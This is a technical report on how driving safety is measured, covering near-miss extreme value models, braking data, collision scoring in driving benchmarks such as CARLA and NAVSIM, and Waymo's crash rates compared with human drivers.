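None of these measures gives a crash rate by itself. The early conflict method used a fixed ratio, such as one crash per 10,000 serious conflicts, but researchers had to estimate that ratio from crash records, so the method still depended on them. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains how extreme value theory avoids this dependence. Hydrologists also use the theory, which estimates the chance of events more extreme than any on record from the distribution of milder extremes. Researchers first applied it to crashes in 2006, using post-encroachment times to estimate right-angle crashes at urban junctions.

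Liu and colleagues used a common version of the method:

1. They found the lowest time to collision in each conflict. A crash corresponds to a value of zero.
2. They kept only the conflicts below a threshold of $w$ seconds.
3. They fitted a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below the threshold those conflicts fell.
4. They extended the curve to zero to estimate the chance of a crash.

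The chance that a conflict below the threshold becomes a crash is then

$$R = \left(1 + \frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ reflects how widely the conflicts spread below the threshold, and $\xi$ describes the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail has a definite end, beyond which the model considers events impossible.

If the threshold is 1 second, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $\xi$ is −0.2, the chance that a conflict becomes a crash is (1 − 0.8)⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,100. If a camera records ten of these conflicts a day, the junction should have about 1.2 crashes a year.

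The predicted number of crashes is very sensitive to the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is −0.15 instead, the same calculation gives about 8 crashes a year. If it is −0.25, the tail ends exactly at zero and the calculation predicts no crashes. Even a good fit to hundreds of near misses may not show which value is right, because there is no data in the part of the curve used for the prediction. The method also requires the process to be smooth enough that the same curve continues from near misses to crashes.

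### Predictions against police records

The Leeds study compared such predictions with the crash records for its five junctions. Liu and colleagues identified conflicts in simulated traffic instead of filming real vehicles, because planners want to compare layouts before they build them. They used two simulators, one that moved vehicles by fixed rules and one that used a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic from 19 countries. Each simulator ran the morning peak hour five times for every junction.

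With the machine-learning model, the predicted crash rate fell within the 95% interval around the recorded rate at all five junctions when the researchers fitted a curve to each run separately and averaged the predictions. When they pooled the conflicts from the five runs before fitting, only three of the five predictions fell within the interval. At one junction, pooling changed the prediction from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, while police recorded an average of one.

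Five out of five is also less impressive than it looks, because the intervals are so wide that guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction, without any simulation, would also have scored five out of five. More encouragingly, the highest prediction from the separate fits, 4.25 crashes a year, was for the junction that had the most crashes, 2.67 a year.

To convert $R$ to an annual total, Liu and colleagues scaled up from a morning peak to every hour of the year, which probably makes their predictions too high. Their printed formula also multiplies $R$ by the number of observation periods in a year but leaves out the number of conflicts in each period. Unless $R$ already accounts for that number, this omission makes the predictions too low. Some of the agreement with the police records could therefore come from these errors cancelling out.

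The rule-based simulator scored zero out of five, and at four of the junctions the fitted curve didn't meet the usual conditions for a valid estimate. The simulated drivers followed almost identical paths and their near misses came in clumps, so there was no smooth tail to extend. Earlier studies had more success with the same driving rules after adjusting them to traffic recorded at the junctions they studied, a step Liu and colleagues deliberately skipped.

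Counting the simulated crashes directly gave much worse results. The machine-learning model produced 27 crashes in five simulated hours at one junction, equivalent to 47,304 a year, and none at three others. The model had been trained on many real near misses but hardly any real crashes, so it was better at imitating near misses.

### Hard braking in two American states

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder sign of danger, hard braking, on far more roads. They used wheel-speed data from cars running Android Auto, Google's in-car software, to find when a car slowed more sharply than a set limit. They compared the rate of hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as crashes did.

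Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after the researchers allowed for road type, number of lanes and whether the segment had ramps. One short stretch of Californian freeway, where traffic joins and leaves within 100 m, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average rate of hard braking.

The link between hard braking and crashes was much weaker in California, where the coefficient was 0.02, than in Virginia, where it was 0.23. If the model uses the natural logarithm of the braking rate, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both effects are statistically significant, but a planner couldn't use the Virginia coefficient to predict crashes in California.

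The braking data also came from recent months, while the crash data came from earlier years. The comparison can therefore detect lasting features of a road, such as a bad merge, but can't show whether a change in braking this month predicts a change in crashes next month.

### Crashes that near misses don't cover

Li and colleagues cite two conditions for treating near misses as a substitute for crashes. The two should have similar causes, and places or drivers with more near misses should also have more crashes. Their own results address only the second.

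The first condition is doubtful for some types of crash. A driver who falls asleep may hit a tree without braking, so hard-braking data would miss the danger, as would measures that compare pairs of vehicles. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, try to cover such crashes by also calculating the time until a vehicle would hit a kerb or the central reservation. The Leeds study couldn't test the link for each crash type because its police data didn't distinguish them, and it had too few crashes to analyse minor and serious ones separately.

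The best threshold also varies from place to place. Liu and colleagues chose thresholds that gave a stable fit for the machine-learning traffic, and these ranged from 0.8 to 2 seconds. A standard limit of 1.5 seconds would have included too many ordinary encounters at one junction and excluded useful near misses at another.

### Driverless cars as observers and as drivers

Some recent studies use driverless cars mainly to record traffic. A 2024 paper by Anis and colleagues applied extreme value theory to 20-second recordings from the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The 2025 paper did the same with another company's recordings from 28 sites along one boulevard in Miami.

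In the Miami model, "crash occurrence risk" is the chance that time to collision falls below a chosen threshold, not the chance of a crash. For conflicts between vehicles away from junctions, the model scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model can therefore predict which short periods will contain a severe near miss, but the score doesn't show that those periods or places have more crashes.

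Other work scores the driverless car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment, Part II* describes driving tests that use both time to collision and post-encroachment time. In one test, an oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane, and the score depends on how far time to collision has fallen before the car starts to move aside. A car that moves at once scores 0, and one that waits 1.5 seconds, which the test treats as a typical human delay, scores 1. If the encounter starts 4 seconds from collision, the slower car starts to move 2.5 seconds before the projected collision. Some driving benchmarks also include time to collision in an overall score.

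### Does a relation learned from people hold for machines?

*To Err Is Human* (2021) noted that time to collision has been a useful sign of increased risk for human drivers. There are good reasons to doubt that the same numbers apply beyond human drivers.

The first is reaction time. Suppose a car is 10 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 1 second. A person who takes a second to react hits the car in front before braking. A computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds still has 8 m left and must brake at 6.25 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. A ratio of crashes to near misses measured in human drivers would therefore overestimate the computer's crash risk.

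A driverless car's faster reactions don't make the car behind it, which usually has a human driver, react any faster. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that highly automated cars, including Waymo's, were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor in their crashes. A ratio of crashes to near misses based on human drivers may therefore be too high when a driverless car closes in on another vehicle, but about right when a human driver closes in on the driverless car.

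People also drive differently around these cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that drivers changing lanes left a median gap of 7.58 m when they moved in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 m when they moved in front of a human-driven one. The difference was small compared with the variation between drivers, but it remained when the researchers compared cut-ins at similar speeds. If the car behind is closing at 2 m/s, the shorter gap reduces the time to collision from 4.8 to 3.8 seconds. The driverless car would therefore record closer encounters even if it drove the same way as the human-driven one.

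Machines can also crash without any near misses beforehand. Suppose a car brakes early for every pedestrian it detects, never letting the time to collision fall below 2 seconds, but fails to detect one pedestrian in 100,000. A curve fitted to the other 99,999 encounters would probably predict no crashes at all. People have lapses like this too, but they also make small misjudgments all the time, so the severity of their near misses varies more smoothly up to the point of a crash.

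Researchers could drop the human ratio and fit extreme value curves to each driverless system's own near misses. That would account for the system's reaction time and following distance, although they might have to refit the curves after a major software update. It wouldn't solve the problem of the undetected pedestrian, and they would still need crash records to check the predictions.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce the road testing that automated driving needs, including extreme value methods. Every approach had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and none could fully replace testing on real roads. Near misses are more reliable evidence when an engineer compares two versions of the same car on the same routes, because the people around it and most of the ways it can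 fail stay the same. But a version with fewer near misses could still have a new blind spot.

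## How do driving benchmarks weigh collisions against progress?

Many driving benchmarks combine collisions and progress into one score, so their designers must decide how much progress a collision cancels out. The main benchmarks differ widely on this, and one older test that is still in use measures collisions but not progress.

### Collision rates on recorded drives

In 2023, researchers mostly tested camera-based planners on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded drives. In this open-loop test, the planner receives camera images from one moment of a drive and plans the car's position at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. The evaluator measures how far the plan is from the path the human driver took. To get the collision rate, the evaluator places a box the size of the car at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps a vehicle or pedestrian recorded at that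 time.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this check found collisions that never happened. The evaluation code drew road users on a grid of squares 0.5 m wide, so two cars that passed close to each other could share a square and be counted as colliding. The check found collisions in about 2% of the human drivers' own paths, although the cars had hit nothing. With squares of 0.6 m, the share rose to 3%. Most planners' published collision rates were well below 1%, so errors of this size could easily change a ranking.

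A planner could also score well on the test without camera images. Zhai and colleagues built a small neural network that received only 21 numbers describing the car's recent movement and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.31% for UniAD and 0.14% for VAD, which both use cameras. The difference between VAD and this network was only two or three plans out of 4,819. However, the command contained part of the answer, because it was based on where the human driver went in the next three seconds.

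### What the corrections changed

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found further faults. The recorded road users cannot react to the planned path. The box also keeps the heading the car had at the start, even in a turn, so the check misses some collisions and invents others. The formula itself was a third problem:

$$CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i$$

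Here $N$ is the number of planned positions, and $I_i$ is 1 if the car overlaps something at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. If one plan in 100 hits another car at the last of its six positions, the collision rate is 1/600, or 0.17%, although 1% of the plans contain a collision.

Li and colleagues counted a plan as a collision if any of its positions overlapped another object. They also estimated the car's heading from its path and reduced the grid squares to 0.1 m. Because a plan can avoid every road user and still leave the road, they added a kerb collision rate, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the first one, two and three seconds of each plan.

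| Planner | Collision rate | Kerb collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going straight at its current speed | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Network with speed and command but no cameras | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with cameras and speed | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras and speed | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank images | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, with its speed input set to zero | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Even with the corrected rules, the network without cameras had the same collision rate as UniAD. Going straight ahead did about as well as a version of VAD that had cameras but no information about its own speed (1.09%). This is largely because the command in about 87% of the recorded test samples is to go straight, and a car that carries on as before will usually avoid a collision for three seconds.

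In the last row, VAD's speed input was zero and it planned to stay almost still. This gave it the lowest kerb rate in the table but by far the highest collision rate, presumably because the recorded traffic behind drove into it.

A planner can also lower its collision rate by doing something dangerous that the rate does not count, such as hitting kerbs. UniAD normally includes a final step that moves the planned path away from other road users. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, this step cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the kerb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

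### The nuScenes rate today

Researchers still publish nuScenes collision rates, though usually next to results from newer benchmarks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained VAD to recognise traffic lights and signs, and its collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.17%. Zhai and colleagues had equated a difference of that size, 0.05 percentage points, with two or three plans.

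The comparison figures in that paper also seem to mix two calculation methods. The 0.49% collision rate for BEV-Planner, Li and colleagues' simple planner, matches their results from the corrected method, while the 0.71% for ST-P3, an older planner, matches results from the earlier method. A reader would conclude that VAD, at 0.22%, collides less than half as often as BEV-Planner. When Li and colleagues applied the corrected method to both, VAD's rate was 0.54%, slightly higher than BEV-Planner's.

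A very low collision rate on ordinary recordings is also weak evidence of how a planner handles emergencies. The planner SparseDrive has a nuScenes collision rate of 0.08% in the same comparison, but it crashed in 52.7% of runs when *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) tested it in NeuroNCAP's emergency scenes. Extra training on artificial emergencies reduced its crash rate to 28.2%. Similar training improved UniAD substantially in open-loop tests, but only modestly on NeuroNCAP.

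### A penalty for each infraction

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for closed-loop tests, in which the car has to follow a route through simulated traffic. Its driving score combines collisions and progress by multiplication. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for a route is

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes, $p_j$ is the penalty factor for infractions of type $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of such infractions. The leaderboard then averages the scores over all routes.

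Each pedestrian hit multiplies a car's score by 0.50. A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50 out of 100, while a car that drives perfectly until it gets stuck 45% of the way through scores 45. The stuck car would have to complete more than half the route to rank higher.

In March 2025 CARLA replaced the multiplied factors with a sum. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current rule:

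$$DS = \frac{R}{1 + \sum_j c_j\,n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is the new coefficient for each type of infraction. After a single infraction, the two rules give almost the same score.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score for a full route, 2.0 | Score for a full route, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 | 59 |
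| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 | 63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |

The pedestrian example therefore comes out the same under the current rule. Like nuPlan's collision score, both versions ignore impact speed.

### Why CARLA changed the rule

The two rules give different scores once infractions add up. Two pedestrian collisions on a full route leave a score of 25 under the old rule and 33 under the new one. According to CARLA, the designers changed the rule because teams had found that they could score higher by ending the simulation partway through a route than by trying to finish it.

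Suppose a car hits another vehicle four times on each full route, at even intervals.

| Rule | Stops halfway, two collisions | Finishes, four collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 50 × 0.60² = 18 | 100 × 0.60⁴ = 13 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 50 ÷ 2.4 = 21 | 100 ÷ 3.8 = 26 |

Under the old rule, this car scored higher by stopping before the end of the route. That mattered because planners collided often. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that *Leaderboard 2.0* scores never rose above 6.8 out of 100. Under the new rule, a car whose infractions are spread evenly along the route always raises its score by driving further.

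Stopping early can still raise a car's expected score if the danger lies in one place. Suppose a car has driven 60% of a route perfectly and reaches a crossing where it may hit a pedestrian, after which the road is clear. If it stops there, it scores 60. If it goes on and the chance of a collision is $q$, its expected score is 100 − 50$q$, which is higher than 60 for any $q$ below 0.8. In both versions, a car that maximised its driving score would therefore drive through even with a 79% chance of hitting the pedestrian.

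Under CARLA's new penalty, an infraction lowers the score less if the car has already committed others. CARLA describes the penalty as linear, but only the sum in its denominator grows linearly. Hitting a pedestrian lowers the score from 100 to 50 on an otherwise perfect route, but from 33 to 25 if the car has already run five red lights. Under the old rule, the collision would have halved the score in both cases.

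### Bench2Drive's version of the score

*Bench2Drive* tests driving on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each with a risky situation. It builds on *Leaderboard 2.0*, so it multiplies the penalty factors together. Infractions have less time to accumulate on short routes, and scores are much higher than on CARLA's own leaderboard. The benchmark also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction. This is stricter than collision-free success because running a red light also counts as a failure.

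*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a May 2026 study from Bosch, lists a driving score of 89.15 and a success rate of 70% for SparseDriveV2, one of the best planners on the benchmark. If every successful route scores 100, the other 30% average about 64. A car would score close to that if it completed a route but collided with one vehicle, and fairly close if it completed the route but ran one red light. It would also score 64 if it stopped after 64% of the route without any infraction. The two published figures don't show which of these happened.

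Results also depend on how the evaluator treats slow driving. CARLA's original rules multiply the score by as little as 0.70 if the vehicle drives much slower than surrounding traffic. *Bench2Drive*'s rules leave this penalty out of the driving score, report speed separately and allow more time per route. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's original rules and 73.86 under *Bench2Drive*'s. Repeated runs of the same planner can also differ by about five points, so a lead of two or three points in a single run may be luck.

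### Multipliers and averages in NAVSIM

NAVSIM scores a four-second plan against recorded traffic, using the at-fault rules described earlier. Its main score is

$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is the collision component, scored 1, 0.5 or 0 as in nuPlan, so an at-fault collision with a vehicle or a person reduces the whole score to zero. $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. Time to collision, progress along the route ($EP$) and comfort ($C$) each range from 0 to 1. Papers usually multiply all of these by 100. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), NAVSIM's second version also multiplies penalties by a weighted average, and adds rules on traffic lights and driving direction, among others.

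Within a single scene, NAVSIM penalizes collisions much more heavily than CARLA. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score for a completed route in CARLA but reduces the score to zero in NAVSIM. NAVSIM is also much more lenient on a car that doesn't move. A plan that makes no progress but is otherwise perfect scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 58%, where CARLA would give zero. A plan that makes full progress but fails on time to collision also scores 58%. nuPlan's formula is similar, but it has another multiplier that gives a car zero for the whole scene if it fails the "making progress" test (Karnchanachari et al.).

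NAVSIM gives a scene zero if the planner has an at-fault collision with a vehicle, but the harshness of this penalty largely disappears when scores are averaged over thousands of scenes. If one planner never collides but averages only 80% on progress, and is perfect on everything else, it scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or 92%. A planner that has such a collision in 2% of scenes but is otherwise perfect scores 98%. For planners near the top, a rise of one percentage point in the collision rate lowers the score about as much as a drop of 2.4 points in progress.

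CARLA and NAVSIM therefore both allow progress to make up for collisions. CARLA does so within a route, and NAVSIM does so across scenes.

### Does the NAVSIM score predict closed-loop results?

NAVSIM takes far less computation to run than a closed-loop test, so it would be useful if both ranked planners in the same order. The Bosch study collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had both a full set of NAVSIM scores and a *Bench2Drive* driving score.

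| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision component | Progress | *Bench2Drive* driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

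The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The full NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the *Bench2Drive* driving score, while progress alone correlated at 0.83 and the collision component at 0.45. The older measure of distance from the human driver's path had a correlation of −0.36 in a separate set of seven planners, which was too weak to distinguish from chance.

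NAVSIM thus seems to predict closed-loop scores much better than the distance measure did. But this does not mean that avoiding collisions matters less than progress.

One reason is that the collision scores are nearly equal, with six of the eight planners scoring between 98.1 and 98.6. NAVSIM's main test has 12,147 scenes, so that range corresponds to about 60 scenes, and small chance differences can reorder the planners. Progress scores range more widely, from 78.7 to 91.3, which makes their ranking more stable. With so few planners, leaving out just one, SafeDrive, would also raise the correlation for the collision component from 0.45 to about 0.67.

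The *Bench2Drive* driving score also includes progress, since route completion is one of the two factors it multiplies, so a measure of progress ought to predict it fairly well. The study didn't compare NAVSIM's collision component with the number of collisions in *Bench2Drive*, which would test more directly whether that component predicts safety. The planners also differ in their sensors, networks and training data, and the better ones may be better at everything.

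### Why did SafeDrive drop?

SafeDrive scores best of the eight systems on the collision component. By that measure, it had an at-fault collision in roughly 0.5% of scenes, compared with 1.5% for SparseDriveV2. It ranks third on the NAVSIM score but fifth in *Bench2Drive*, more than 22 points behind SparseDriveV2.

The Bosch researchers attribute this to excessive caution. They say SafeDrive keeps so far from other road users that it drives too slowly, collects speed penalties and runs out of time. They also say small delays can snowball, for example when a slightly slow car misses a green light.

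Slow driving is a plausible explanation for SafeDrive's drop in *Bench2Drive*, but the study's own data don't support it very well. The driving scores in the comparison follow *Bench2Drive*'s rules, which leave out speed penalties. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, yet both beat it in *Bench2Drive*. If slow driving were the cause, they should have dropped too.

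SafeDrive may still get stuck in reactive traffic in ways that a four-second replay can't show, or it may have trouble with CARLA's artificial images. Part of the roughly seven-point gap to Hydra-NeXt could also be normal variation between runs. A breakdown of SafeDrive's failed routes into collisions, timeouts and other infractions would settle the question, but the study compares only overall scores.

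### What can a single score say about safety?

Under CARLA's current rule, each of these drives scores 50:

- The car completes the route and hits a pedestrian.
- The car completes the route, touches nothing and runs four stop signs.
- The car drives half the route perfectly and then gets stuck.

Most people would not consider these equally safe, but the score alone doesn't distinguish them. A higher score also doesn't always mean fewer collisions, as the comparison between SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 in NAVSIM shows. A combined score ranks planners using a particular weighting of collisions against progress, and a different weighting could reverse the order.

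A very high score limits how many routes or scenes can have included collisions. In *Bench2Drive*, any collision lowers a route's score by at least 35 points, so a planner that averages 99 can have had collisions on at most about 3% of its routes. At 89, near the top of the current standings, the limit is about 31%, which isn't very reassuring. In NAVSIM, an at-fault collision with a vehicle or a person reduces the scene's score to zero, so a planner that scores 93.5 had such collisions in at most 6.5% of scenes.

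Combined scores are still useful for development. A planner whose score rises from 46 to 89 under the same rules has almost certainly become a better driver, and a team that makes hundreds of small changes needs a single number to rank them. Guan and colleagues advise against naming one "best method" across benchmarks and recommend a separate column for each kind of test. The Bosch researchers also want leaderboards to display the components of the score prominently.

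For safety, the most useful component of a driving score is usually the collision count, reported alongside how much the car drove. CARLA's software already calculates the number of infractions of each type per kilometre, so a paper that reports a driving score could also report how many pedestrians the car hit per kilometre without running new tests.

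## How often do driverless cars crash compared with human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, according to both the company's own figures and an outside study. The size of the difference depends a great deal on which contacts count as crashes. Researchers calculate these rates by dividing the number of real crashes on public streets by the distance driven, whereas driving benchmarks count collisions on selected routes. Most of the US evidence concerns Waymo because it publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

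### Which contacts companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Under these rules, a crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company must report it if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A car can also be "involved" without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking contributed to a collision between two other cars.

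Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, a company has to report a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

Before June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the crash count included cases where a driver rolled into a stopped driverless car at a red light and scratched its bumper. Companies now usually don't have to report such a scratch unless it damages an expensive sensor, but they still have to report the contact if the driverless car rolls into the other one. NHTSA says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many of the cases in which the automated car was standing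 still.

That could remove a large share of the reports. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and the automated car was stationary in 429 of them (58%). A chart of reports per mile that runs through June 2025 could therefore show a sharp drop even if the cars drove exactly as before.

### From reports to a rate

Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes with a given outcome, such as an injury, and divides by its "rider-only" miles, which are those driven with no human driver in the car, with or without passengers. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven little on freeways so far. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, and cars parked in a valid space, because police records don't count such vehicles either.

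Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers should use the rate of crashed vehicles rather than the rate of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When a Waymo car and a private car collide, Waymo's rate includes only its own vehicle and its own miles, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high relative to the human rate.

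Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and split their driving evenly between them. Their average is four. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, a fair human benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 crashes per million miles. Waymo does this calculation with many small areas.

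The second correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so for every 68 reported there are about 100 in total. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this. It doesn't do the same for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so its human rates for those are probably somewhat too low.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo (2026) announced the latest figures on 24 September, covering 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

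| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the counted vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate, compared with 82% lower with the correction.

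The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. One more crash would change the reduction from 95% to 93%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived, so the count could still rise a little.

Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. At that rate, 271 million miles would result in fewer than three deaths, too few for a useful comparison.

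The previous update, published in June (Waymo, 2026), covered 220 million miles and gave almost identical reductions. The totals are cumulative, so about four fifths of the miles in the latest update were also in the previous one, and some of the consistency that Waymo presents as a strength comes from this overlap. If the injury rate had doubled over the latest 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Quarterly figures would show a decline in safety much sooner, though with more random variation.

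The size of the reduction in each city also depends more on the human injury rate there than on Waymo's. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This variation in the benchmark is the main reason the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

### Hit from behind

The next table compares injury crashes by type. The expected number is how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

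| Crash type | Expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes than for the other types. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, the front-to-rear reduction was 41%. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

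Waymo's table combines front-to-rear crashes in which its car hit the vehicle ahead with those in which its car was hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* separates them for crashes between two vehicles. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the margin of error includes no difference.

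The airbag figures are consistent with this. In about five out of six crashes where an airbag deployed, it did so only in a vehicle other than the driverless car. A car that rear-ends another is hit at the front, where an impact is more likely to set off an airbag.

Most of the remaining rear-end crashes probably begin when a human driver fails to stop. Waymo's total includes these crashes, but a count of only the crashes where Waymo was at fault would exclude many of them.

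### The Insurance Institute's count

Researchers at the Institute, which insurers fund, accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless total instead of adding missing ones to the human total.

1. They merged 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 into 977 incidents, because companies often filed several reports on the same crash.
2. They dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, such as driving over small debris. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
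3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the costly sensors and the company's name on the car. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. An airbag deployment always counted as a yes, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough on its own. They counted the maybes along with the yeses, which gives 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%.

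As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found them in 68% of the yes group, 42% of the maybe group and 16% of the no group, so their judgements were clearly related to what happened. These percentages suggest that their count of 159 was slightly too low, although they concluded that it was, if anything, too high. The no group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with signs of police involvement to about 180 across the three groups. Not every police visit produces a crash report, but if all of these had, and Waymo's share were typical, its rate would be about 13% higher and still well below the human rate.

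Of the 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those happened with no human driver in the car. Those 64 crashes occurred over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

The reduction varied widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives figures of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but that figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own method, its injury rate there is 84% below the benchmark.

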